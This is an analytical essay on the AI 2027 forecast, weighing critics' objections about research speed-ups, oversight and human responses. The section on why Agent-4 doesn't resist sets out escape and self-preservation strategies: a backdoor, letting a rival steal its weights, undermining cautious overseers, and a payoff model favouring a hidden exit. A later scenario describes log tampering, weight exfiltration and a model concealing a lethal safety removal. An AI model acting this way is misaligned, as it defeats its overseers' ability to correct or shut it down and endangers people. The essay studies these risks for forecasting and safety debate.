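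Judging by the scenario's numbers, OpenBrain seems to have more room to slow down than its leaders believe. In August, before Agent-4 arrives, OpenBrain's progress multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is 10. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3 and use it to design a more transparent system. If OpenBrain did this, it would still have a larger multiplier than DeepCent had in August, though it would have to spend part of its effort on the new design while DeepCent kept improving.

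The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a closer race, in which two American companies start 2027 only one month behind OpenBrain. The team chose this because several real companies seemed to be competing for the lead when they wrote it. The smaller gap halves the time OpenBrain could spend on a pause, but the US government could order all three American companies to pause together, which it can't do with DeepCent.

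By the time the warnings arrive, stopping has also become harder in other ways. Agent-4 controls much of OpenBrain's daily operation and handles its cybersecurity, which makes sense because the company fears Chinese spies and Agent-4 is superhuman at hacking. Shutting it down would slow the research and weaken the company's defences. Each task the staff hand over makes a later shutdown more disruptive. The worried researchers, however, tell the Oversight Committee that the project's dependence on Agent-4 is itself a reason to stop.

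### Ordinary office politics

In the race ending of AI 2027, Agent-5 does ordinary corporate politics and lobbying extremely well. It knows the company's internal messages, answers faster than anyone else and usually gives better advice. None of this requires an AI that can talk anybody into anything. AI 2027 deliberately avoids that claim, partly because its authors aren't sure even a superintelligence could do this to a typical person, and partly because they expected readers to find it hard to believe.

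Agent-5's audience is also easy to win over. The committee has already decided that the AIs are probably safe, nothing bad has visibly happened since, and its members are worried about China. Officials in Washington are also thinking about voters, jobs and the opposition party. AI 2027 says the story would work even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist.

According to Alexander, the team argued about whether to include superhuman persuasion and ended up weakly predicting that it is possible. He reasons that the most charming people alive are at the far end of a bell curve, and how far the curve stretches depends on how many people there are. He sees no evidence that they have reached a natural limit, so an AI might go beyond them. But he adds that the scenario doesn't change much if superhuman persuasion is impossible.

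The staff's deference is more believable if the argument leaves out its most disputed assumption about AI. The argument then depends more on an assumption about people, namely that leaders will take good advice and a few quiet months as evidence that an AI is safe.

### What the tabletop exercises can show

The AI 2027 team tested its ideas about people in tabletop exercises. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in one of them. About a dozen people took part, in roles that included a US President, a chief of staff and a single representative of the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. The AI improved at the pace forecast in AI 2027, and a dice roll decided its values. In Adler's game, it put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. Adler points out that a real superintelligence would probably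 make better plans than he did.

*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a session that works in much the same way. Players take the parts of governments, the public, the AIs and a leading AI company, with separate roles for its leadership and safety team. They are supposed to act as their characters realistically would. A facilitator plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. The game begins in January 2028, when the company has just built an AI that codes as well as its best engineers. The organisers recommend reading AI 2027 beforehand.

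Exercises like these can show that informed people, given such facts and goals, find reasons to keep going. They also expose gaps in a plot. The AI Futures Project says the exercises and its research forced it to be much more concrete about what each side would do. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* describes the Cambridge research centre's similar game as a way for decision-makers to stress-test their assumptions.

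The tabletop exercises can't show whether AI would improve this fast or turn out misaligned, because the rules and the dice determine both. They are also a poor test of whether the staff would lose track, because a player spends half an hour on one to three months of events and never has to face a day's output from 250,000 AIs. They can't measure how often real leaders would defer either, since the players have nothing at stake and may have read a story in which the leaders do. The sessions held before April 2025 may have differed in their details, but a person had to play the AI in those too.

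Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) provides some support from outside the team. It reports on an AI game whose developers found that technology companies generally end up racing. The companies stress safety when they talk to governments but often give it low priority internally. This makes the race less likely to be a quirk of the AI Futures Project's own sessions, although the finding is still about people playing a game.

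### If the AIs still think in English

Much of this would change if the first AIs to automate AI research still thought in "mostly-faithful English chains of thought". AI 2027 concedes that its story would then be "importantly different and more optimistic". A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the reasoning that leads to the model's answer.

Even with readable reasoning, 250,000 copies would write too much, too fast, for people to read more than a small part of it. But when something looked wrong, people could open the record and see what the AI had been trying to do, without relying on its summary. Older AIs would also be more useful as checkers, because they would be reading English. Alexander suggests that a model as weak as GPT-4, too limited to plot anything itself, could monitor both the reasoning and the messages between AIs.

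The staff would also have weaker reasons to defer. The safety team could show the executives sentences in which an AI discussed deceiving the company, instead of readings from a tool known to give false alarms. Those who were worried could then meet a burden of proof that is almost impossible to meet in the scenario. OpenBrain would still have a rival and depend on Agent-4, so its leaders might still vote to carry on, but they could no longer say that the evidence was inconclusive.

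The readability of real models' reasoning is therefore one of the better signs of whether real staff would end up in OpenBrain's position. Companies can partly choose how readable it stays. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gives up some performance to keep its models reasoning in English, and Alexander hopes that real researchers considering neuralese will remember what it led to in the scenario. He also allows that, with luck, the technology that makes neuralese practical will also produce simple AIs that can translate it, so companies could try monitoring again.

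## The objection that human researchers would stay essential

Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes the blog Second Thoughts, doubts that OpenBrain could speed up its research so much while any of it still depended on people. He made this argument on the forum LessWrong soon after AI 2027 came out, and Kokotajlo and Lifland both replied. His main point is a fuller version of the argument from Amdahl's law, which is that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much faster the whole can get.

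### How much work could stay at human pace

Suppose that AI does part of the research *k* times faster than people would, while a share *h* of the original work still goes at human pace. The overall speed-up *S* is

$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

and the most work that can stay at human pace for a given speed-up is

$$h = \frac{k - S}{S(k-1)}$$

If Agent-3 does all its work at its coding speed, 30 times human pace, and keeps that speed through the summer, OpenBrain's multipliers leave room for very little slow work:

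| Month in 2027 | Speed of the AIs | Progress multiplier | Most work that can stay at human pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 30 | 4 | 22% |
| June | 30 | 10 | 6.9% |
| August | 30 | 25 | 0.7% |
| September | 50 | 50 | None |

An overall speed-up of 10 in June leaves less than 7% of the work at human pace, and that share includes waiting for experiments and anything else that faster AIs don't shorten. By September, the AIs and the research as a whole both go 50 times faster, so none of the work can stay at human pace.

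People who did that remaining work would be doing much more than watching. In June, a project that once took 100 days takes 10, and people could be working for 6.9 of those days, in which case OpenBrain would spend most of its time waiting for its staff.

Newman thinks AI research involves too many different activities for the slow part to shrink this quickly. Besides designing and running experiments, a company has to collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs, try out models informally and check that they are safe. He expects each subject that companies teach models, such as law or business planning, to need its own training methods and probably its own experts. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others, and the hardest will limit how fast research can go.

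Kokotajlo and Lifland reply to the simpler version of the objection that better-chosen experiments also speed up research. This loosens the limit on how much work can stay at human pace. If Agent-3's experiments were three times as informative, OpenBrain would need to work only 3.3 times faster to reach June's multiplier of 10, and 28% of the work could stay at human pace in June and 4% in September.

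Newman replied that research isn't simply pace multiplied by the quality of experiments, so a gain in one activity can't make up for every delay in another. He also expects AIs to learn to choose experiments well only after they can carry them out, which would be too late to help with the early acceleration. He said Amdahl's law often becomes a problem when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast, and the takeoff forecast ends with a multiplier of 2,000.

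### What the milestone includes

Newman gave an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AIs are no help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays at human pace, and research can go at most 100 times faster. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who isn't one of the scenario's authors, replied that AIs that are only as good as people at those ten activities would still do them 30 times faster, which would raise the limit to 3,000 times.

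Newman answered that speed doesn't help if the work is too poor to use. If AIs choose experiments badly, a huge number of fast copies will choose them badly too, and people will still have to choose them. But Greenblatt pointed out that a superhuman AI researcher can, by definition, do the job of the best human researcher. An AI that chose experiments badly wouldn't qualify as one, so it wouldn't have a multiplier of 25.

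Lifland confirmed that he meant the milestone to cover everything researchers and engineers at AI companies now do to make AIs better at AI research. The AI could be slightly worse than people at a few activities, but no more than that, because it has to do the whole job 30 times faster. Greenblatt reads the milestone very broadly, and expects such an AI to rival the best human experts at basically everything except vision. This startled Newman, who had taken "AI researcher" to mean something much narrower. He later acknowledged that he had misunderstood the term.

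The reply answers the objection to the multiplier, because once an AI can do everything the researchers do, no human step is left to slow it down. But this reply also makes the milestone much harder to reach, since the AI has to master every activity on Newman's list that researchers and engineers do. The disagreement is then over the forecast that people working without AI help would need about four years to get from the superhuman coder to this milestone. Greenblatt suggested that this was Newman's real objection, and Newman agreed. He considers even the range of 1.5 to 10 years unreasonably short, though he offered no figure of his own.

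A longer human-only time would matter most if the multiplier also stayed low. If people working without AI would need 20 years, and a few hard-to-automate activities kept the multiplier at 5 until the end, OpenBrain's scientists would have four years, rather than five months, before the AIs could replace them. The engineers would still lose their coding work at the start, and the scientists would eventually lose their work too, but until then the scientists' judgment would be the company's scarcest resource.

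Even if Newman is right, the people who stay may not be researchers. They would be whoever does the activities that AI can't. Another participant in the discussion mentioned that somebody has to repair hardware that fails during long training runs. That would keep technicians busy while the researchers had nothing to do. Greenblatt doubts that outside experts would matter much either, except as a source of data. He said that people who improve a model's creative writing today don't have to be great writers. Newman has never worked at an AI company, and said he wanted to ask people who have worked at one what the work includes.

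Greenblatt thinks a shortage of computing power is a better argument against very fast progress than a shortage of human skill. He imagines a billion digital copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, thinking 1,000 times faster than humans. Mathematics needs almost no computing power for experiments, so he would expect it to advance more than 1,000 times faster. AI research does need experiments, but he thinks better taste and flawless execution could make the same chips over 100 times more useful. He considers the scenario's multipliers too high and its estimates of how long humans alone would take somewhat too long. He therefore expects somewhat slower progress than the forecast, with a substantial chance of much slower progress. A shortage of chips would hold back both the AIs and the people, so it would delay when OpenBrain's scientists became unnecessary, but it wouldn't give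 them more to do.

### From coding to judgment

The scenario depends on AIs that are good at coding soon becoming good at judging research. Lifland expects this because long coding projects already require judgment. A computer can check a short program almost instantly, but a project that takes a person months has vague goals and few points where anyone can check progress. An AI that can finish such projects has learned to work without clear feedback, and he expects that skill to carry over to research. He also considers research taste a fairly general skill.

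Newman takes up this argument in *When Decades Become Days*, a longer essay about what would have to be true for superintelligence to arrive as soon as it does in AI 2027. He agrees that AIs will have to learn to decide how to approach a large project and to notice when they are on the wrong track. But he says they may struggle to learn this from coding, or the skill may not carry over to other work. He points out that AI models outperformed the average radiologist at a range of image analysis tasks long ago, yet still weren't ready to do a radiologist's job.

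A commenter on LessWrong objects to an earlier step in the scenario, the training of Agent-2 in January 2027. The commenter predicts that training on games, coding challenges and research tasks won't produce the engineering skill and research taste that the scenario gives Agent-2, but allows that companies might still be on their way to automating AI research by then.

If the commenter is right, OpenBrain reaches spring 2027 with AIs that write code quickly when somebody tells them exactly what to write. The engineers would specify and check that code, and the scientists would still choose the experiments. If the AIs gain engineering skill on schedule but lack research taste, the engineers lose their old work, as in the scenario, but the scientists keep theirs. Lifland said there were some early signs that research taste and management could be automated, though he warned against relying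 too much on those signs. He and his critics were predicting how well skills would transfer in AIs that didn't exist yet.

### The date of the first superhuman coder

People have to build the first superhuman coder without much help from AI, because the large speed-ups come later. Newman thinks this is harder than it sounds. Engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code, so automating even 80% of their work would take AIs with a much wider range of skills. And by Amdahl's law, automating 80% of the work in research would make it at most five times faster, even if the AIs did their part instantly. If they did it 30 times faster than people, research would be 4.4 times faster.

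The limit is tighter in practice because progress also depends on chips and data. Newman concludes that a fivefold speed-up requires automating far more than 80% of the work, unless AI helps in another way, such as choosing better experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect such help, and most of their multiplier of 5 comes from using the chips better.

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal attacked the forecast's date for this milestone. The problem is the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. If every doubling is shorter by the same percentage, even infinitely many of them take a finite time. With the scenario's first doubling of four months and its 15% reduction each time, the total is

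$$\frac{4}{0.15} \approx 27 \text{ months}$$

If the count starts in April 2025, the AIs would be able to do tasks of any length by the summer of 2027. The date hardly depends on how difficult a superhuman coder is to build. For example, titotal noticed that the scenario's graph started from a horizon of 30 minutes when it should have been 15. Halving the starting horizon adds one doubling, but by then a doubling takes only 17 days.

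The simulations behind the timelines forecast used slightly different numbers. The first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, so the limit comes after 45 months. Another reader ran the simulations from a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

The past data can't settle which curve is right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the same measurements, and both matched them very well. By 2030, one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. The model also implied that AI research in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated that AI had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

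The AI Futures Project paid titotal a $500 bounty and agreed to correct several mistakes and unclear passages. Lifland also agreed that the scenario's graph didn't represent the team's actual model. But he and Kokotajlo maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They first wrote that the critique wouldn't significantly change their median date, then amended this to say it might.

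Kokotajlo later gave a better reason for the accelerating curve, in replies to readers of the December 2025 model from the AI Futures Project. Suppose that a person's results on a task start at *h*₀ and improve at a rate *h* with every hour of work. An AI starts higher, at *a*₀, but improves at a slower rate *a*. The AI is ahead on short tasks and the person on long ones, and they are equal when the task takes

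$$t^* = \frac{a_0 - h_0}{h - a}$$

As the AI's rate of improvement approaches the person's, this crossover time grows without limit. Once the AI improves faster than the person, no task is long enough for the person to come out ahead. Kokotajlo concedes that in reality both would eventually level off, but he thinks the conclusion still holds.

A reader objected that an AI could be superhuman long before that. A person might do ten years of actual programming in a career, so an AI with a ten-year horizon would exceed anything one person could do. Kokotajlo agreed that it was reasonable to assume a steady doubling time and require a shorter horizon for full automation. The choice makes a large difference, because when somebody set the December model to a steady doubling time, the date for automating a company's coding moved to 2042.

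None of this shows that people would remain essential after coding is automated. If titotal is right, the scenario gives too little reason to expect OpenBrain's engineers to be replaced in March 2027, but they could still lose their work in the same order over a longer period. But titotal also suggests that the time horizon may not measure something that makes a good human researcher, so an AI could do extremely well on the tests and still be unable to replace one.

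### Learning inside the company

OpenBrain's AIs improve almost entirely inside the company, with little time to learn from how people use them. In *When Decades Become Days*, Newman contrasts this with Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, which has tested its cars on real roads for years. When Waymo rented a parking lot in San Francisco, the cars started honking at one another in the middle of the night. The team seems not to have expected this, and found out only because many cars were using the lot at once.

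Newman expects similar surprises when a company tries to speed up its research so much. He cites the Google engineer Jeff Dean, who says that a system spread across many computers generally needs redesigning each time it grows by a factor of 100. Kokotajlo accepted that people tend to underestimate how long projects take, and that his team's forecast might need correcting for this. Lifland gave this tendency less weight because his own recent forecasts had erred by expecting progress to be too slow. His median date for artificial general intelligence had moved from around 2060 to about 2031 in the three years before the discussion.

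The AIs' lack of outside experience is a stronger objection to the end of the scenario than to the part about the staff. An AI can't learn to run a business without some contact with customers, but AI research already happens inside the company, on its own computers. OpenBrain's AIs could be poor at many ordinary jobs and still be better than its researchers at AI research. Surprises would keep the researchers essential only if the researchers dealt with them better than the AIs did.

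Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think outside experience matters for AI development too. In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy gradually. They expect people and organisations to keep control. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to the essay, summarises them as also expecting controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply this to superintelligent AI, an idea they consider incoherent as usually described.

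Under this objection, people at OpenBrain would direct the AIs, set limits on what they may do and check the results. The scenario's engineers do some of this too, but it keeps people essential only if the company waits for their approval. OpenBrain would then have to leave most of its 250,000 AI copies idle, or their work unused, until somebody had checked it. If real companies accept that delay, the AIs could still write nearly all the code, but the staff wouldn't lose track of the research as they do in the scenario.

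In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they find it hard to see a middle ground between their view and AI 2027. But in November 2025 they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, and the six agreed on a good deal about the near future. They all expect that when AI automates one part of AI research, people will move to another, and the process will be "bottlenecked by something else". They expect research to speed up, but not dramatically.

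They expect this to end if companies build what they call strong AGI, AI that can learn, adapt and handle new situations at least as well as the best people. When a new bottleneck appeared, such an AI would be better than people at moving to it. Newman's bottlenecks therefore keep OpenBrain's researchers essential only as long as the researchers can learn the next job faster than an AI can. AI 2027 predicts that companies will reach that point soon after AI research is fully automated. Narayanan and Kapoor think that strong AGI can't be developed in a laboratory alone, because it has to learn from the real world, and this limits how fast it can develop.

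They also disagree about what test results show. As of November 2025, both groups thought it possible that AIs would match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think this would make the underlying jobs easy to automate, and they expect people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen also see a gap between test scores and useful work but think it is smaller. They treat tests of AI research tasks as important evidence of how close companies are to automating that research.

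The joint text doesn't support the scenario's dates. All its authors thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and the median forecasts of Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AIs begin to improve themselves. An AI company that no longer needed its human researchers would be strong evidence against their thesis.

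### Whether a company would try

FutureSearch, the forecasting firm that contributed to the supplements, doubts that many real companies would focus their AIs on their own research the way OpenBrain does. Its forecasters' median date for the superhuman coder was 2033. As a reply in *Comments on AI 2027* points out, they didn't write the scenario itself.

On the day AI 2027 came out, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) published *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*. They argue that the scenario requires at least one leading company to devote most of its resources to AI for internal use, but OpenAI, which they considered the most likely model for OpenBrain, was talking more about revenue from consumers. They also expect research to go more slowly than in the scenario, because experiments can take weeks, months or longer and researchers need to know a great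 deal about their organisation and colleagues to make good decisions. An AI would also have to wait for the experiments, so only the need for this knowledge gives experienced staff an advantage.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) examined what the companies seemed to be doing by October 2025. It found that Anthropic was concentrating on speeding up its own research, and that its staff used its coding agent, Claude Code, extensively. OpenAI had moved strongly towards consumer products, such as its video app Sora, though it had also built a coding agent, Codex. Google DeepMind still emphasised basic research and had always invested heavily in developer productivity. According to FutureSearch, xAI and Meta were mostly building consumer features.

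FutureSearch calls this "light" evidence for its view, which seems right. A company's products don't show how it divides its computing power internally, and a coding agent it sells can also speed up its own work. A month later, both sides in the Asterisk text agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic were explicitly planning to automate their own research as fast as possible. The scenario also requires only one company to do this.

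On that last point, FutureSearch argued that even if Anthropic was the only leading company focused on speeding up its research, it was also the one most concerned with safety, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments, made it more likely to slow down at certain levels of risk. This argument depends on Anthropic keeping to a policy that it is free to rewrite. FutureSearch considered Google too large, slow and heavily regulated to behave like OpenBrain.

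If FutureSearch is right about the companies, researchers could keep their jobs even though AIs could do the work, because most of the AIs would be working for customers. The researchers' position would then depend on what the company found profitable, and a manager could change their position by moving chips from serving customers to research.

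## Objections to how the people and the AI behave

Several readers accept that AI research could speed up about as much as it does in AI 2027, but doubt that Agent-4 or the people at OpenBrain would behave as they do in the story. Some find Agent-4 too passive, and others think people would step in sooner.

### Why Agent-4 doesn't resist

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory, and Agent-4 does nothing to prevent it. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, asked why. Agent-4 knows the techniques for detecting misalignment, so it could predict when the staff would catch it. It also handles cybersecurity, so it could read their messages about it.

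Kokotajlo called this a good objection, in an exchange that the AI Futures Project reprinted in its round-up of reactions. He had already thought of it and decided against changing the story. He said Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but not good enough at corporate politics to get its way. The committee might decide out of Agent-4's sight and cut the memory before it found out. Escaping while the staff were still collecting evidence would have been extremely risky. If Agent-4 is good enough at politics to win, he added, that is what happens in the race ending, so the objection may only make the slowdown ending less plausible.

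Dai answered that doing nothing is risky too, if the committee might really vote for a shutdown. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the committee shuts Agent-4 down with probability *s*. Agent-4 could instead prepare a hidden way out, which works unless the staff discover it. They do so with probability *d*, and then they certainly shut it down. Agent-4 does better by preparing whenever

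$$1 - d > 1 - s, \quad \text{that is, } d < s$$

The committee splits 6–4, so *s* could easily be near one half. Agent-4 would then gain from any plan that is more likely than not to go unnoticed.

Dai suggested a few such plans. Agent-4 could leave a backdoor in the company's network, or let a competitor steal its weights and blame the difficulty of defending against hackers. It could also help the people who want to go faster, for instance by revealing wrongdoing by cautious committee members. He doubted that OpenBrain could cut the memory in secret, because somebody would have to plan, code and test the change without the system in charge of security noticing.

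Kokotajlo agreed that these strategies were plausible, although he thought the backdoor and the theft might be riskier than Dai supposed. None of the strategies had come up in the team's tabletop exercises, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. He told Dai that this was the best objection the team had received.

Kokotajlo's weakest answer is that Agent-4's abilities are uneven. Poor political skills could explain why Agent-4 doesn't win over the committee, but they don't explain the missing backdoor, because Agent-4 is superhuman at hacking.

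Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, makes the same point in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*. He notes that Agent-4 will have read AI 2027, including the ending in which the committee shuts it down. To the scenario's question of why Agent-4 would try to escape its data centre, Harms replies, "This scenario is why!" He expects it to take control of its own machines, copy itself elsewhere and set up contingencies that take effect if OpenBrain shuts it down. He considers only the race ending realistic.

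If Dai and Harms are right, the committee's October vote matters less than it seems. Six members could decline to defer and still lose control, because the staff had already put Agent-4 in charge of the company's defences.

### A version in which Agent-4 fights back

The AI Futures Project explored this possibility in a later scenario with three competing American companies. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped the scenario's main author choose its events, which they broadly agree are at least plausible.

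In this version, Agent-4 foresees in September that OpenBrain may catch it. It lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and hides the theft, rather than copying itself onto outside machines, where it would have little computing power, no allies and no excuse if someone noticed. OpenBrain still cuts off the shared memory in October, but by then DeepCent has a full copy.

OpenBrain's alignment researchers write their memo, as in AI 2027, and a whistleblower leaks it. After that the staff have little say. The President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a model from the rival company Elaris Labs, to test each other. Within a week the AIs run hundreds of tests that people would have needed months to devise. Agent-4 has already tampered with its logs, and the human scientists find the results ambiguous. But the White House judges Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned and shuts it down.

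The officials here act on the kind of inconclusive evidence that does not persuade the committee in the race ending. They still act too late, because Agent-4 escapes from DeepCent and spreads its weights across the internet, and more than a dozen countries begin using it. The President transfers most of OpenBrain's chips to Elaris. Humanity survives by making a deal that leaves three-quarters of outer space to Agent-4 and its Chinese ally.

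The employees of the third company, NeuroMorph, behave better than OpenBrain's. One of its models removes a safety check from a hospital's software, and four patients die. The researchers read its logs and reasoning and find that it knew about the danger and didn't tell the engineers. NeuroMorph then raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9%, compared with 3% at OpenBrain. The next model seems better, but NeuroMorph's staff can't rule out that it just misbehaves more subtly. They use it anyway because OpenBrain is pulling ahead.

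People's better behaviour explains only part of the improvement over the race ending. The team also made alignment slightly easier in this scenario and the US government somewhat more competent.

### Whether the copies would act together

Agent-4's scheming requires hundreds of thousands of copies to cooperate, and Patel asked Kokotajlo and Alexander why they would. He said that people also lie and cheat, and that societies cope by dividing power so that people check one another. He thinks a whole class rarely unites against another over a shared interest, though many theories have predicted it.

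Alexander replied that groups have often conspired against others, especially when one group had an overwhelming advantage and everybody could tell who belonged to which group. He expects both to be true of AIs and people. Kokotajlo added that the AIs in a data centre would mostly be copies of each other, so they would differ from one another much less than the members of any human group do.

He also doubted that AIs need to be united to win. Cortés interrupted his conquest of Mexico to fight a Spanish expedition that had come to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war during the conquest of Peru. The Spanish took both countries anyway. The comparison works better for an open struggle than for OpenBrain in September 2027, when Agent-4 still depends on secrecy. If its copies split into factions then, the staff would be more likely to find one that gave the others away.

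### Whether people would step in sooner

Philip, the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, thinks the scenario underestimates how angry the public would be about AIs that can hack on their own. The AI Futures Project stood by its prediction that only 4% of people would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 poll. It expects the most frightening abilities to stay secret, and it noted that climate change, which worries many people, had scored 1% the month before. In the scenario, the figure for AI reaches 20% in October, after a whistleblower leaks the alignment researchers' memo about Agent-4 to the press.

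Anton Leicht, another critic in the round-up, expects that as AI becomes more important, a backlash will slow it down. The project replied that OpenBrain does most of its work in secret, before the public has much to react to. Leicht had predicted this answer, and argued that companies must keep releasing successful products to justify ever larger investments. The project thinks private demonstrations would satisfy investors for the year or so that the acceleration takes.

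A lot therefore depends on whether OpenBrain can keep its best systems to itself. In the MIRI piece, Harms doubts that it can, because companies need to publish models to attract talent and investors, and both employees and executives love to talk about success. In the later scenario, the companies release models closer to their best. Its main author said on the AI Futures Project blog that this is one reason the public and the government react more strongly in that scenario. He also finds it plausible that people "won't care until it's too late". One reader had told him that an AI would probably have to kill about 10,000 people by accident before attitudes shifted that much.

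A reviewer on LessWrong gave a 50% chance that AI 2027 is right that warnings would not make people much more careful. The reviewer expected three to six serious projects instead of two, which would make an alarm more likely, and thought there was a fairly good chance that medium-sized problems would become detectable before AIs surpassed people at deception. Earlier warnings would give the staff more time to fix the cause, though the staff could also use that time only to train away the symptoms.

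Harms thinks AI 2027 portrays people as too sensible. He expects AIs like Agent-3 to lie to their operators and try to escape, and only alignment researchers to care. Executives would respond as they do to misbehaving employees, by looking for better management techniques, and would learn to ignore alarms after enough ambiguous ones. He is more hopeful about the engineers, whom he expects to keep reviewing a lot of code directly, so they would lose track of the work more slowly than OpenBrain's engineers do in the scenario.

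Patel had similar doubts about politicians. He said a president who saw an AI doing office work might just expect a better office worker in two years, and that a Washington journalist had told him members of Congress weren't thinking about much stronger AI. Kokotajlo answered that OpenBrain alarms the President on purpose. If the President learned of the danger from a whistleblower, he might seize control of the company, but as an ally he can remove the red tape that slows it down.

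Alexander also expects governments to react early to at least some of the risks. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he predicts that they will face hard security questions as soon as AIs master hacking. But worrying about security is compatible with racing, as OpenBrain's clearances and defence contract show. Vice President JD Vance, who alluded to AI 2027 in a May 2025 interview, was unsure whether the US could pause an AI that was getting out of control. His reason, which OpenBrain's leaders also give, was that China might not pause.

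The Croatian news site tportal, summarising a Guardian article, quotes two experts who doubt that institutions could change so quickly. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, says society has enormous inertia. Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, says that even a superintelligent military computer wouldn't simply fit into strategic documents developed over twenty years. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that officials would accept nearly everything Agent-5 recommends within months. It is less persuasive about OpenBrain, where ten committee members can change course in an afternoon. Inertia would also slow any government that wanted to intervene.

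Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova, who both play poker, discussed on their podcast whether people would see through a manipulative AI. Silver said that good poker players can see through manipulation. Konnikova replied that this is easy in poker, where everybody is trying to beat you, but harder in life, where you have to stay open to real cooperation. The Oversight Committee faces the harder case because it wants Agent-5's help.

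### Whether the story persuades more than it should

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, calls AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He mostly approves of what he takes to be its aim, frightening people into action, but he thinks it is convincing because of its narrative techniques rather than its forecasting.

The team concedes part of this. The AI Futures Project writes that "much of this is guesswork", and Alexander told Patel that the team wanted to make superintelligence in 2028 "feel earned", as a novelist would. He also found the story persuasive himself. He had been thinking about AI for over a decade, but an arms race with China seemed obvious to him only after he read a specific account of how it would start.

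To see why this could mislead, suppose that the race ending takes six steps: the staff fall behind, Agent-4 turns out misaligned, the evidence against it is inconclusive, the committee carries on, the quick fixes fail, and Agent-5 serves Agent-4. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is

$$0.8^6 \approx 26\%$$

The 80% figure is only an illustration, but a reader could find every scene convincing and not notice that the whole sequence is unlikely. *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), a post on the NeuroLogica blog, similarly calls the scenario unlikely but its basic elements "all individually plausible".

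Even if this one sequence is unlikely, the staff could lose control in other ways. Among the scenario's authors, Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI ends in disaster at about 70% and Alexander at about 20%. Alexander also gives only about a 20% chance that AI advances as fast as it does in the scenario.

The team's step-by-step method creates another problem, because choosing the most likely next event each time leaves out anything with less than an even chance. The AI Futures Project discusses this in its reply to an alternative scenario by a writer called Yitzi, in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the acceleration. If each had a 30% chance, none would make it into AI 2027. But if they were independent, the chance of at least one would be

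$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$$

Harms calls the result "unrealistically smooth". This smoothness particularly affects the human characters, because a revolt by the public or the staff could have a 30% chance of happening at several points and still never appear in the scenario.

The project's main defence, made by Lifland, is that a detailed forecast gives people something specific to argue with. Taylor Lunt, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, quotes Alexander's hope that readers would say "no, that's totally wrong" and write their own version, and then writes one. Dai's objection is an even better example, because he could point to the exact moment when he thought Agent-4 should have acted, and the project later published a scenario in which it does.

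People can also score concrete predictions afterwards. *Introducing AI 2027* admits that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast had the US restricting chip exports to China more than a year too late, and predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't come. But he told Patel that he had deleted the forecast's last chapter because the automation of AI research made everything after 2026 too confusing. His good record therefore covers the years before the acceleration, and is little evidence of how people would behave during it.

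The project's first two bets with sceptics would not show whether executives carry on after an inconclusive warning. One is about whether AI reaches the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, and the other is about whether AI 2027 turns out as accurate as the 2021 forecast. The project has asked for bets of the form "if there's an intelligence explosion in 2027–2028, X will happen", which could show this.

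Even the team can't always tell whether an outcome is realistic or just a product of how the scenario was written. The later scenario's main author was surprised that it ended so much like the slowdown ending, and didn't know whether this reflected something real or his own lack of imagination. He had the AIs' final deal hold largely because that was easier to model than a war. Patel thinks the outcome is much less stable, and compared the scenario to a hash function, where a slight change to the input produces a completely different result.

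In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus took Kokotajlo's statement that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario as confirmation of his own criticism. A delay counts against the scenario's dates, but it doesn't show that the characters behave unrealistically. The later scenario's author expects many of the same dynamics if the acceleration comes in 2030 or 2035.

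## How much of the research AI does in real laboratories

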